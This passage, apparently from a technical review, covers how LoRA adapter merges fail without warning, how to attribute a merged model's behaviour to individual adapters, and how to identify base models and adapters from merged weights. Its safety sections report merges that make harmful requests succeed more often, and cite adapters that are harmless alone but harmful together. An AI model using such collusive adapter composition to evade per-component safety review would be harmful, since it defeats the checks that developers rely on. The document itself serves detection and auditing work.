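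The 0% for bf16 is hard to take literally, because any update contains some entries small enough to be lost when added to an ordinary weight. Sandha and colleagues lost two thirds of their entries in that format, though Guo and colleagues may have had a much larger update. One part of Guo and colleagues' training taught the agent the exact wrapper that its code needs, through many small weight changes, which are the most likely to be lost. An adapter trained without that part produced a correct wrapper in 0 of 12 cases, compared with 12 of 12 for the full version. Guo and colleagues do not report how the 4-bit merge scored, but they chose to keep the adapters separate on a bf16 base.

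A developer can find losses of this kind by subtracting the base weights from the merged weights in each layer and comparing the norm of the difference with the norm of the intended update. If the base is quantized, the developer needs to dequantize both sets of weights first. A layer whose difference is zero has received nothing from the adapter.

### The wrong multiplier

Software can also compute the wrong scaling factor from α and the rank r. For α = 16 and r = 64, the default rule α/r gives 0.25. The alternative α/√r, meant to stop high-rank adapters from learning too slowly, gives 2. Omitting the division gives 16. If a developer trains with the square-root rule and a merge script applies the default one, the adapter's update is merged at an eighth of its intended strength. If the adapter was trained with the default rule and the script applies α alone, the update is 64 times too large.

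The second kind of mistake has occurred in public software. According to the reply in the Gemma thread, mlx-vlm, a library for training and running image-and-text models on Apple computers, multiplied by α without dividing by the rank until its developers fixed it. The user in that thread had trained with r = 8 and α = 16, so the correct multiplier was 2, but the faulty code would have used 16. An update eight times too strong may turn the output into nonsense, which makes the error noticeable. An update eight times too weak is harder to notice because the resulting model resembles the base.

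A correction like this can cause errors when older adapters are merged. If the matrices A and B were trained with the faulty code's multiplier of 16, merging them with the corrected formula would give an eighth of the intended update. A correct merge uses the multiplier from training, even if it came from a bug.

Sometimes the developer cannot look up α. Gupta and colleagues re-created a training method whose inventors had used Tinker, a remote training service that does not show users the value of α. The inventors' paper gives α = 16, but Tinker's guide gives 32. At rank 8, these values correspond to multipliers of 2 and 4, and Gupta and colleagues chose 4.

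Anyone who has the base, the adapter and the merged model can measure the multiplier directly. For a merge of one adapter, take the difference W − W0 for a matrix and find the number c for which cBA comes closest to it:

c = ⟨W − W0, BA⟩ / ⟨BA, BA⟩

⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of two matrices. The value of c should equal the training multiplier times the coefficient λ. A low c shows that the update was applied too weakly. Either a wrong multiplier or rounding can cause this, and in the Nemotron merge rounding would reduce c to about 9% of its expected value. The fraction of weights that changed helps to tell the two causes apart, because a wrong multiplier scales every entry of the update by the same factor, whereas rounding leaves most weights unchanged.

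### Tokenizers, chat templates and missing weights

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, which selects the row of weights that represents that token in the model. Fine-tuning sometimes adds tokens, for instance to mark the start of a tool call. If a merge script then copies the tokenizer from the base model, that tokenizer splits the marker into ordinary word pieces, and the model receives input it wasn't trained on. The model can then fail to use its tools or to stop generating text, even if its weights are correct.

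The chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into one long text with markers around each turn and sometimes standing instructions at the top, causes similar trouble. Gupta and colleagues found that the Hugging Face template for Llama adds a short block of instructions that the original code for one of their training methods left out. The template for Nemotron-3.5 deletes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation by default. Sandha and colleagues kept that reasoning in, and the unmodified model averaged 63.3 on Terminal-Bench, while Nvidia reports 60.7. The two figures come from different teams, so the template may not explain the whole gap. Still, 2.6 points is more than the adapter gained on three of the four other programming benchmarks they ran. A developer can check for a mismatch by converting one short conversation into token numbers with the training set-up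 and with the merged model's files, then comparing the two lists.

An adapter file may also hold whole layers that training changed directly, such as a new output layer for classifying texts. PEFT lists them in a field called `modules_to_save`. A merge script that looks only for pairs of A and B matrices will leave these layers out. A bug report about this field, in the public tracker of the software company Red Hat, describes a newer version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, stopping with an error on the company's adapters. Older versions had run "without ever complaining", but according to the report, the problem affected the adapters' classification accuracy. One suggested workaround is to empty the field. This removes the error message, but an adapter that does contain extra layers could then lose them without warning.

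Finally, software matches weights by name, and different programs name the same matrix differently. The script in the Gemma thread shows how a mismatch can go unnoticed. It calculates the merged matrices, prints how many there are, and then writes each one to the new checkpoint, skipping any whose name it cannot find there. It could therefore print the full count and write nothing. The thread does not establish that this happened, and the user was getting error messages for other reasons. The reply suggests comparing the printed count with the 378 pairs in a similar public merge, but counting the matrices that differ between the base and the finished file would be safer.

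This error can also occur when adapters are kept separate. Sandha and colleagues found that vLLM ignored 80 of the 232 parts of the model that an earlier Nemotron adapter covered, without raising an error. The Gemma thread also mentions a bug in mlx-vlm's server that dropped the adapter after the first request. Anyone who used that server as the reference for a merge would then have compared the merged model with the bare base model.

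### A type checker for image workflows

ComfyUI is a program for generating images and video in which users connect models, adapters and processing steps as boxes in a diagram. It checks that a model goes into an input meant for models, but not which family the model belongs to. In *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) applied a LoRA adapter for SDXL, one family of image models, to the older SD 1.5. The adapter loaded because 486 of its 2,364 weight arrays had the same names as layers in the wrong model. The resulting picture looked much like one made without the adapter.

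Ma and colleagues then used a language model to classify all 10,134 problem reports and discussion threads in ComfyUI's public repository. It identified 753 failures caused by incompatible parts, of which 237 (31.5%) produced no error. Four other language models gave mostly the same labels on a sample, but the team did not check the labels by hand. The true share of failures without an error is probably higher, because users who see no error may never report the failure.

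Their checker, ComfyTy, looks for such conflicts before anything runs. It uses written rules about what the inputs to each kind of box must have in common. For example, the rule for loading a LoRA adapter requires the adapter and the model to have the same architecture and size class. ComfyTy identifies each file from its filename or, more reliably, from the names and shapes of the arrays inside it. It then carries these facts along the connections in the diagram and checks whether all the rules can be satisfied at once. If they can't, it reports the smallest set of conflicting requirements and the boxes they came from. It treats boxes without a rule as unknown.

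ComfyUI's own check accepted all 500 faulty workflows that researchers created and confirmed by running them. ComfyTy rejected 332. It also rejected 72 of 108 failures rebuilt from users' reports, including 64 of 88 crashes but only 8 of 20 silent failures. It raised no false alarms on 765 working examples and typically took about 5 milliseconds. In a test with ten experienced users, its reports raised the share of silent faults they diagnosed correctly from 36.7% to 83.3%.

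ComfyTy raised no false alarms partly because its LoRA rule is lenient. Many people use SDXL adapters on Pony, a model fine-tuned from SDXL, and ComfyTy allows this because the architecture is the same. A similar rule for language models would also accept a Llama 3 adapter on Llama 3.1, a mismatch that the exact name comparison used by Aharon and colleagues would catch. The LoRA rule also doesn't check an adapter's multiplier, so it would miss a scaling error.

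### Signs and checks

| Error | Visible sign | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Small update rounded away in bf16 | Merged model behaves much like the base | Divide the norm of the actual change by the norm of the intended update |
| Adapter trained on a 4-bit base, merged into the 16-bit original | Answers differ somewhat from those seen in training | Run fixed prompts on the training set-up and on the merged model |
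| Update merged into 4-bit weights | Some or all of the new behaviour is missing | Count the stored values that changed in each layer |
| Multiplier too small | Weak effect or none | Calculate c and compare it with the training multiplier times λ |
| Multiplier too large | Exaggerated or garbled output | Same calculation |
| Different tokenizer or chat template | Ignored tools, wrong format, answers that do not stop | Compare the token numbers for one short conversation |
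| Extra trained layers left out | Poor classification, or new tokens that do not work | List everything in the adapter file other than A and B matrices |
| Weight names that do not match | Weak effect or none | Count the matrices that differ between base and merged model |
| Adapter for another architecture that partly loads | Intended style or skill is missing | Compare array names and shapes before loading |

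## Can a behaviour of the merged model be traced to one adapter?

A merged model may turn out to be worse at maths, or more likely to help with harmful requests. The direct way to find out which adapter caused the change is to rebuild the merge without one adapter, changing nothing else, and run the same test on both versions. The difference between the two scores is that adapter's removal effect.

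To rebuild the merged model without the suspect adapter, a developer needs the base model, the other adapters, the coefficients, the merge rule and the number format. If the merge used plain addition, anyone who has the merged model, the suspect adapter and its multiplier can instead subtract that adapter's update and get close to the same result. Subtraction doesn't work with TIES, because removing one adapter changes which parts of the others are kept. With DARE, the developer also has to repeat the same random draws, or the two versions will differ by more than the missing adapter.

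Suppose a merged model averages four adapters, each with a coefficient of 0.25. After removing one, the developer can leave the others at 0.25 or raise them to about 0.33 so that the coefficients still add up to one. Raising them strengthens the remaining three adapters, so the change in score reflects both their increased strength and the missing adapter.

The effect of removing an adapter also holds only for the set of adapters it was merged with. For instance, Aharon and colleagues attribute a 12-point swing in GSM8K losses to their wrong-base adapter, but that figure comes from merges of a few adapters at full strength.

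### Why effects that add in the weights need not add in behaviour

For a small enough update τ, a model's output f for an input x changes roughly in proportion to the update. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) writes this as

f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + J(x; θ0)ᵀτ

Here θ0 stands for the base weights, and J gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. If this approximation were exact, the effects of two updates on the output would add up.

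Attribution to a single adapter stops being exact when the adapters change different layers. Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply their input by a weight of 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Adapter A raises the first weight to 2, and adapter B raises the second to 2. Either one alone raises the output to 2, a gain of 1. Together they raise it to 4, a gain of 3, because B's layer doubles a number that A's layer has already doubled. *CrossMean* (2026) describes the same problem in full-size merges, where each layer receives its inputs from the merged layers before it, and these differ from its inputs in the separate models.

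Test scores can also hide an adapter's effect, because each answer is marked only right or wrong. Suppose the base model scores the right answer above the best wrong one by a margin of 3, and A and B each reduce the margin by 2. With either adapter alone the margin is 1 and the answer is still right, but with both it is −1 and the answer is wrong. The test score falls only when the adapters are combined, even though their effects on the margin are additive.

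Attribution would be easy if each update affected only its own kind of input. *DivMerge* (2025) and *A Spectral Framework* both call this ideal weight disentanglement, meaning that the merged model behaves as if it contained only one task's update on inputs from that task, and like the base on all other inputs. Real merges can look close to additive inside the layers, but *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that the interference lies in the small non-additive part, and that the direction of this part matters rather than its size. A developer who measures only its size could therefore miss the damage.

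According to *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026), the same merge can also look clean or conflicted depending on the input. A twenty-fold contrast in interference was visible when the prompts used a chat template that the models had not been trained on, but not when they used the training format. An attribution is therefore only meaningful together with the test set and prompt format that produced it.

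### How to share out a joint loss

In an invented example, the base model scores 70 on a test, 68 with adapter A, 69 with adapter B, and 50 with both. Removing A from the merge leaves B and raises the score to 69, so A's removal effect is 19 points. B's is 18. These effects add up to 37 points, although the merged model scores only 20 points below the base. Separately, the adapters lower the score by 2 points and 1 point, a total of 3. The other 17 points are an interaction, meaning a loss that occurs only when both adapters are present, and each removal effect includes all 17.

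The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the total without double counting. It adds the adapters one at a time, notes how much the score changes when each one joins, and averages over every possible order. For n adapters, the share of adapter i is

φi = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other adapters, |S| is the number of adapters in S, and v(S) is the score of the merge that contains only the adapters in S. In the example, adding A lowers the score by 2 points if A is added first and by 19 if it is added second, an average of 10.5. Adding B lowers the score by 1 point if B is added first and by 18 if it is added second, an average of 9.5.

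| Points lost | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adapter alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Restored by removal from the merge | 19 | 18 | 37 |
| Shapley value | 10.5 | 9.5 | 20 |

*Compositional RL* (2026) uses the same rule to divide credit among language models that reason together, and only this rule meets all four of the conditions the paper lists. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and a member's share under two combined scoring schemes is the sum of its shares under each.

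These conditions make the division fair but don't identify the mechanism. The rule splits the 17-point interaction in half, and no merge in the example gains 10.5 points when A is removed. The removal figures are therefore a better guide to which adapter to drop. The Shapley value is more useful for comparing many adapters, because shares that add up to the total loss are easier to read than overlapping ones.

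### Cheaper approximations

A full account requires scoring every possible set of adapters, which means 2ⁿ merges for n adapters, counting the bare base. Four adapters need 16 merges and ten need 1,024. At ten minutes per test, ten adapters would take about a week and twenty about 20 years. Noise is a problem even for a single pair, because an interaction combines four scores. If each score has the 1.3-point standard error of a full GSM8K run and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the test could easily miss an interaction of 3 or 4 points.

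Removing one adapter at a time takes only n + 1 merges for n adapters, but it can miss damage that more than one adapter causes independently. If the model scores 50 with adapter A alone, with B alone and with both, removing either one doesn't raise the score, so neither appears responsible. Testing each adapter alone would expose these two but would miss interactions like the one in the first example. Testing all pairs takes 45 merges for ten adapters and misses effects that need three or more adapters.

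A developer can also vary one coefficient at a time. Aharon and colleagues tried four values, some of them negative, for each of their four adapters. For the adapter labelled "math", the best value on their GSM8K tuning problems was −0.5, meaning that subtracting half of the adapter improved the maths score. On the full tests, the resulting merge did better than plain addition but not better than task arithmetic or TIES. The result is therefore weak support for negative coefficients, though it does show that an adapter's name is a poor guide to what it contributes.

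A developer can keep the number of merges manageable by testing a random sample of adapter combinations, as Rahamim and colleagues did. They conclude that how much of its skill an adapter keeps depends mostly on the adapter itself, because adapters that had survived every merge also did well with partners that usually fail. That would make attribution easier, but the test covered only those resilient adapters, each of which held the answer to a single question, and doesn't show whether fragile adapters depend on their partners. The merges also measure only what an adapter keeps, while a developer investigating a fault needs to know how the adapter affects the rest of the merged model.

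Other shortcuts avoid building the combinations. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the base model and models each trained on one part of the data to calculate the scores for every combination of parts. The calculation relies on assumptions about how that kind of training combines, which merged adapters may not meet. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) compares pairs of models by their average activations (the numbers that pass between layers) on ten samples per dataset, and by their gradients, which show how each model's error would respond to small changes. Such measures can suggest which pairs to test first, but a developer still has to test the merge to find out how much damage a pair does.

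### When one component changes the safety of the whole

*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) traces the safety concern to a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, who showed that merging skill models into a safety-trained model in the ordinary way makes it less safe. Later studies found that the rate of harmful responses can rise sharply in the worst cases.

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) report results for enough combinations of models to work out the effect of removing a component. They merged an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with a maths model and a code model, using task arithmetic, and tested the results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests. The components are fully fine-tuned models rather than LoRA adapters. The safety scores below are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is safer.

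| Components | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, unmerged | 21.5 | 18.7 | 81.1 |
| With maths | 26.5 | 28.9 | 54.6 |
| With code | 38.0 | 31.1 | not reported |
| With maths and code | 32.0 | 38.4 | 13.1 |

On HarmBench, adding the maths model to the instruction-tuned one raises the success rate by 5 points, but adding it when the code model is already present lowers the rate by 6. The Shapley rule divides the 10.5-point rise from adding both into 11 points for the code model and −0.5 for the maths model. On SORRY-Bench, the maths model worsens the result whether or not the code model is present, and its share is 8.8 of the 19.8 points. The maths model therefore accounts for almost half the rise on SORRY-Bench but none of it on HarmBench. Each test has a few hundred prompts, so chance could account for some of this difference. Ma and colleagues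 also searched for the best settings for each method, so the coefficients may differ from row to row, and these comparisons isolate a model's effect less well than removing it and changing nothing else would.

The effect of adding a model also depends on the merge rule. Adding the code model cuts the GSM8K score from 54.6 to 13.1 under task arithmetic, but only from 55.4 to 53.0 under TIES. A developer would therefore be right to blame the code model for a maths failure in the task arithmetic merge, but wrong to blame it in the TIES merge, even though both merges combine the same models.

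A merged model can also be less safe than any of the models it combines. When Ma and colleagues used TIES to merge an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with a maths model, harmful requests from SORRY-Bench succeeded 79.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% and 69.6% for the two models separately. At least 10 points of the merged model's rate therefore come from combining the models and can't be traced to either one alone.

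Their method is meant to prevent such conflicts. It uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for each component, then applies each component's update only to the weights that are important for that component and no other. On Mistral, the HarmBench rate was 16% with this separation step and 63% without it, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence of destructive collisions between safety and maths. But the step also lowered the GSM8K score from 72.9 to 50.3, almost exactly the instruction-tuned model's own score (50.2). The step may have improved safety partly by removing most of what the maths model contributed.

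In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade how harmful a medical prompt is and another to refuse harmful requests, then averaged the two models. Grading accuracy fell from 77.0% to 12.7%, while the refusal rate fell only from 88.0% to 81.1%, even though the two updates point in almost unrelated directions (cosine similarity 0.011). They attribute this to the size of the refusal update, which is four to five times larger than the grading update in every layer.

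The study does not settle whether the refusal update overwrote the grading update. Averaging two models halves both updates, and Choudhary and colleagues do not report how the grading update performs at half strength without the refusal update. If it fails there too, refusal did not overwrite it. This is a serious possibility, because when they retrained the refusal model on far less data, its update became much smaller but grading accuracy in the averaged model was still only 10.5%.

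Merging can also help safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the safety loss caused by the fine-tuning. By contrast, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models back towards their pretrained bases and found that toxicity test scores fell to about the level of the base, while hazardous knowledge scores hardly changed. It argues that such a merge can never be less safe than the base. Its tests are consistent with that claim, but the arithmetic of merging does not guarantee it, and the Mistral result shows that merges of other models can be less safe than both parents.

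*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters that are harmless alone can be harmful together, so approving each adapter separately is not enough to approve the merged model.

### Looking inside the model

Some methods look for the source of a behaviour in the model's internal activity, and most of them need the adapters as separate files. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) sets one piece of an adapter to zero at a time and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. The pieces in the middle and later layers had the most effect. This test is a smaller-scale version of removing a whole adapter, and it requires the base model and the unmerged adapter.

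*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) scales all the pieces of an adapter together from zero to full strength and uses gradients along the way to assign each piece a share of the change in the output. This requires the separate adapter and access to activations and gradients. The same calculation could be applied to several adapters at once. In the two-layer network above, it would assign 1.5 each to A and B, matching their Shapley values without building every combination. The output must change smoothly, though, so the calculation can use the probability of an answer but not a benchmark score.

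An investigator who has only the finished merge and its parent models can compare which components each model relies on. Choudhary and colleagues did this for the 104 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text, in their Gemma models. They replaced heads' outputs with their averages over 128 prompts to find the smallest set of heads that kept performance within 3% of its original level. The merges still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading model had relied on, yet none could grade properly. Some also relied on heads that neither parent had relied on. A merge's reliance on a parent's heads is therefore poor evidence that it kept the parent's skill.

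*CASS* (2026) scores heads and neurons by their activity on unlabelled examples, and needs all the fine-tuned models or their datasets before the merge. It compares each head with the average across all tasks in the merge, so adding a task can change the scores for the existing tasks.

Systems that choose the mix for each request give more direct evidence. In the design that *RouteMark* (2025) studies, a small network called a router sets each component's share, so an operator who logs the shares knows how strongly each component was applied. But the router controls only some of the layers, while the attention layers use a fixed mix of all the components. A large share also doesn't prove that a component changed the answer. To check that, the operator has to switch the component off and run the request again.

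Internal measurements also don't always match behaviour. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) found that merged models usually performed somewhere between their parents, but more linguistic information could sometimes be read from their activations than from either parent's. An internal difference can help identify which adapter to remove first, but only removing it shows whether the behaviour goes away.

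## Can the base model and the adapters be identified from the merged weights?

An investigator can remove an adapter to see what changes only if they know which adapters are in the merge. Without records, they have only the merged file and whatever public models and adapters they can find to compare with it. They have to identify the base model first, because they can see the adapters' updates only after subtracting the base weights.

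### Tests for common origin

A weight fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights that investigators can compare across models to test for a common origin. Such patterns exist because training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same architecture. Fine-tuning and merging usually change existing weights only a little.

The network equipment company Cisco released a free tool for such comparisons, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026. The kit works in two stages. It first compares the models' configuration files, which takes milliseconds. If these leave the answer open, it loads the weights and computes five signals:

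- how the vectors that represent tokens lie relative to one another;
- how the lengths of those vectors are distributed, which reflects how common each word was in training;
- the values in the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning hardly changes;
- how the overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last;
- the direct similarity of weight values in a sample of matching layers.

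The kit combines these into one score and classifies two models as related if the score is above 0.70. It also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, because unrelated models often share a tokenizer.

In Cisco's own test, the kit classified 107 of 111 pairs correctly (96.4%). The four errors involved a model shrunk to a third of its layers and models with a completely rebuilt vocabulary, so they seem to be related pairs that the kit missed. If so, it found 51 of 55 related pairs and raised no false alarms on the 56 unrelated ones. With only 56 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%. Cisco says it calibrated the signal weights on data but doesn't say whether it used these same pairs.

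The kit can probably identify whether a merged model is based on Llama or Mistral, but it is less clear whether it can distinguish Llama 3 from Llama 3.1. Related pairs scored close to 1.0 in the test, so a merge could score that high against several releases from one family. Cisco reports no test of choosing between such releases. The 111 pairs included LoRA merges, but Cisco gives no separate result for these and doesn't mention merges of several adapters.

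### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a fingerprint that still works when someone has tried to disguise a copied model. Each block of a language model contains two matrices, W_in and W_out. W_in maps the block's input to many hidden units, and W_out combines those units into a correction that the block adds to its input. Anyone can shuffle the hidden units by reordering the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way. This doesn't change what the model computes, but a direct comparison of its weights with the original's then shows little similarity. On instruction-tuned versions of four well-known models, shuffling removed more than 93% of the similarity measured by direct comparison.

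The product M = W_out W_in does not change when the units are shuffled, so Thakur and Khoury compare these products. They first take out a part that all trained models of this type share. With d rows and columns, M splits into

M = (tr M / d) I + E

where tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. For example:

```
[ 3  1]       [1 0]   [ 1  1]
[-1  1]  =  2 [0 1] + [-1 -1]
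```

Training tends to build up the identity part whatever the model learns, so finding it in two models is not evidence of shared ancestry. The remainder E is specific to one training history. Thakur and Khoury scale each block's E to length 1, match the blocks of two models, and average the cosine similarities between the matched blocks' E. The average is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

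With Llama 2 7B as the reference, Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a chat model by another team, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta trained much further on program code, scored 0.336. Seven separately trained models with the same architecture all scored 0.0004 or less.

These results distinguish related models from unrelated ones very clearly, but they can't tell an investigator which related model was used. The chat model and Vicuna have practically the same score. The score is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two models came first. An investigator could compute it against every release in a family and choose the release with the highest score, but Thakur and Khoury did not test how often that gives the right answer.

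Their evidence on merges comes from small models. Three LoRA merges on language models with 30 million weights scored at least 0.996 against their bases. In another experiment, they mixed pairs of unrelated toy networks in different proportions, and the score rose with the reference network's share. Real merges usually combine related models, and the score would be much less informative for those because each source model should resemble the result almost equally.

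The statistical evidence is weaker than the gap in scores suggests. The method calls two models related if they score higher than every unrelated model in a comparison group. With seven models in that group, the formal error probability can't go below 1 in 8, however high the score is. The method may also be unnecessary when nobody has disguised the weights, because in tests on such weights, ordinary cosine similarity also ranked every related pair above every unrelated one.

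### Telling one release from the next

Subtracting each candidate base's weights from the merged weights is a better way to choose between closely related models. A LoRA adapter changes only the matrices it was trained for, and a merge copies everything else from the base. If the adapters covered only the attention matrices, for instance, the token vectors and normalisation layers in the merged file should match those of the right base exactly. A related release that had further training should differ in at least some of them. The comparison takes minutes and needs no statistics, but it fails if the developer converted the file to another number format or merged fully fine-tuned models.

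The matrices that did change can also help identify the base. Subtracting the right base from a merge of one rank-16 adapter leaves a matrix of rank 16 plus rounding error. Its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions, drop sharply after the sixteenth. Subtracting the wrong release of the base also leaves the difference between the two releases, which generally spreads over thousands of directions, so the singular values should not drop sharply at that point.

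Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Origin Tracer*, use this idea in a form that works even if someone has shuffled the weights. They give each layer of the base and of the suspect model a single token. With one token there is nothing else to attend to, so the attention step reduces to multiplying the normalised input by two matrices, W_V and W_O. The difference between the two models' results for an input h is then

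h (W_V W_O − W̃_V W̃_O)

where the tilde marks the suspect model. Collecting these differences for a large number of tokens reveals the rank of the matrix in brackets. If the weights were shuffled, the result of the attention step is not directly comparable. The method therefore works backwards from the layer's final output, using the base model's own W_in and W_out matrices to estimate what the attention step must have produced.

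On 31 LoRA models built on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the estimates were close to the true ranks: 8 for rank 8, 19 for one rank-16 adapter, and 517 for rank 512. When an adapter had changed both matrices, the estimate was about twice its rank, as the formula predicts. The main results compare every model with its correct base, so they show that the method measures rank well but don't test whether it can reject a wrong base. Liang and colleagues show only one comparison with a wrong base, for the model Reflection 70B.

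The method also requires that training did not change W_in or W_out, which rules out a large class of adapters. Liang and colleagues did not test merges of several adapters. A plain sum of four rank-16 adapters would have rank 64 in each matrix, so rank alone can't distinguish it from a single rank-64 adapter. TIES and DARE set individual entries to zero, which usually destroys the low rank.

| Test | Separates close releases? | Merges tested |
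|---|---|---|
| Cisco | No result reported | LoRA merges, without a separate score |
| Thakur and Khoury | Not shown: two Llama 2 derivatives scored the same | Three single-adapter merges on small models, and mixtures of toy networks |
| Liang and colleagues | In one case, Llama 3 against Llama 3.1 | Single adapters only |

### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model" (VentureBeat, 2024). VentureBeat's launch article gave the model's base as the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B.

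Outsiders soon doubted this. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the published model had the same MMLU score as Llama 3 70B and a much lower one than Llama 3.1 70B. A score is weak evidence of origin, because further training can raise or lower it. A comparison of the weights posted on GitHub gave more direct evidence, which also pointed to Llama 3.

According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), Shumer blamed the upload, saying that the published weights were a mix of several models and that the version on his company's own servers performed better. HyperWrite then uploaded new weights. In yumemio's discussion thread *Weight diff visualization*, a user compared the first ten layers of a re-uploaded version with both candidates and concluded that it did look like a LoRA adapter on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B.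 The user attributed tiny differences in the normalisation layers to conversion between number formats.

Liang and colleagues later applied their method to Reflection 70B and concluded that it came from Llama 3. They don't say which upload they tested, although the conclusion seems to depend on it.

The benchmark scores were a separate problem. A month after the launch, the founder of Glaive, which supplied the training data, reported that a bug in the evaluation code had inflated some results. He corrected the GSM8K score from 99.2 to 95.2 (VentureBeat, 2024). He also admitted that nobody had checked before the launch whether outsiders could download and run the model properly. Some critics were not convinced, and one pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that matched his account.

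The comparisons support only the conclusion that the first published weights resembled Llama 3 more than Llama 3.1. They do not establish that a merge went wrong. The developers may have trained on Llama 3 and named the wrong base, uploaded the wrong file, or combined several models, as Shumer said. They could also have trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 and merged it into Llama 3. In that case, subtracting Llama 3 would leave a clean low-rank update, as if the adapter had been trained on Llama 3. The merged weights therefore show which base an adapter was merged into, but not whether it was trained on a different one.

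### What an adapter's direction reveals

An adapter's update holds some evidence of which base model it was trained on. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, worked with seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained adapters for eight image-recognition tasks on each version, with three runs per task, for a total of 168 adapters. They treated each adapter's complete update as one list of numbers and measured the cosine similarity between pairs.

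| Adapters trained on | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same base, same task | 0.424 |
| Same base, different tasks | 0.014 |
| Different bases, same task | 0.0002 |

Two training runs on the same base and task start by changing the weights in similar directions, because the same changes reduce the error. Runs on different bases have no such common direction, because the order and signs of the numbers inside an attention head are arbitrary and separately trained models end up with different arrangements. An update for one model therefore looks almost random in the coordinates of another.

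Kawamoto and colleagues used this to identify the base model of an undocumented adapter. They compared the adapter with reference adapters from each base and chose the base with the highest average similarity. This method identified the correct base for all 168 adapters, even when the references came only from other tasks. In that harder setting, comparing update sizes instead was correct only 26% of the time.

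The method works only if the adapter is available as a separate file or is the only one merged into the base. It also might not help with the mismatches that worry people who merge Llama adapters, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 may well be too similar to tell apart this way. The seven CLIP models are distinct releases, and Kawamoto and colleagues did not test near-duplicates. Their explanation assumes that the arrangements in the base models formed independently, and they acknowledge that this assumption can fail for models descended from a common checkpoint.

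### Testing for a known adapter

Once the base is known, the investigator can look for particular adapters in the merge. This requires a register, a collection of candidate adapters whose weights are available. Kawamoto and colleagues start from the combined update S, which for an ordinary merged checkpoint is the merged weights minus the base weights.

Let u_i be the update of registered adapter i, written as one long list and scaled to length 1. Then

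S = Σ b_j u_j + e

Here b_j is the adapter's coefficient times the size of its update, and is zero for adapters that are not in the merge. The remainder e contains everything else, such as unregistered adapters and rounding errors. The inner product of S with u_i (the sum of the products of matching entries) is

⟨u_i, S⟩ = b_i + Σ b_j C_ij + ⟨u_i, e⟩

where the sum runs over the other registered adapters and C_ij is the cosine similarity between adapters i and j. If the adapters are nearly perpendicular and the remainder has little in common with adapter i, the last two terms are small and the inner product is close to b_i. Dividing it by the length of S gives a score between 0 and 1, ignoring the sign.

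Suppose a merge contains two perpendicular adapters, each contributing a vector of length 1 to S. The length of S is √2, so each adapter scores 1/√2, or 0.71. Now suppose the register also contains an adapter that is not in the merge but was trained on the same base and task as one of the two. Its similarity to that adapter is 0.42 on average. If it is perpendicular to the other merged adapter, it scores 0.42/√2, or 0.30. An adapter unrelated to both would score about 0.

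When the register contains both twins, least squares can correct for the overlap. It finds the contributions that together come closest to S:

b̂ = C⁻¹p

where p is the list of inner products and C is the table of similarities between all the registered adapters. In the example, the inner products are 1 for the two adapters that are present and 0.42 for the absent twin. The solution is 1, 1 and 0, so the correction removes the false trace completely. But if the twin that went into the merge is not in the register, there is nothing to correct with, and the absent adapter keeps its 0.42.

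### How often the test is right

Kawamoto and colleagues tried this on mixtures of two, four or seven CLIP adapters, in which the adapter they were trying to find had a coefficient between 0.25 and 2. They compressed each mixture to rank 16 before testing it.

The scores perfectly separated mixtures with the adapter from mixtures without it. But when Kawamoto and colleagues replaced the adapter with an independently trained twin of the same size, the test often failed to tell the two apart. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on such twins, it detected the real adapter only 52% of the time.

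Least squares did worse, detecting 29.6%, the same as the inner product without division by the length of S. This fits the example above, because the register held one adapter from each base, so its members were already almost perpendicular, and it did not include the twins. Dividing by the length of S helps because it removes the overall scale of the merge, but it can't fully compensate for a small coefficient. When the merge contains one other adapter of equal size at a coefficient of 1, an adapter merged at a coefficient of 0.25 scores only 0.24, while an absent adapter scores 0.38 if its twin is present at a coefficient of 2.

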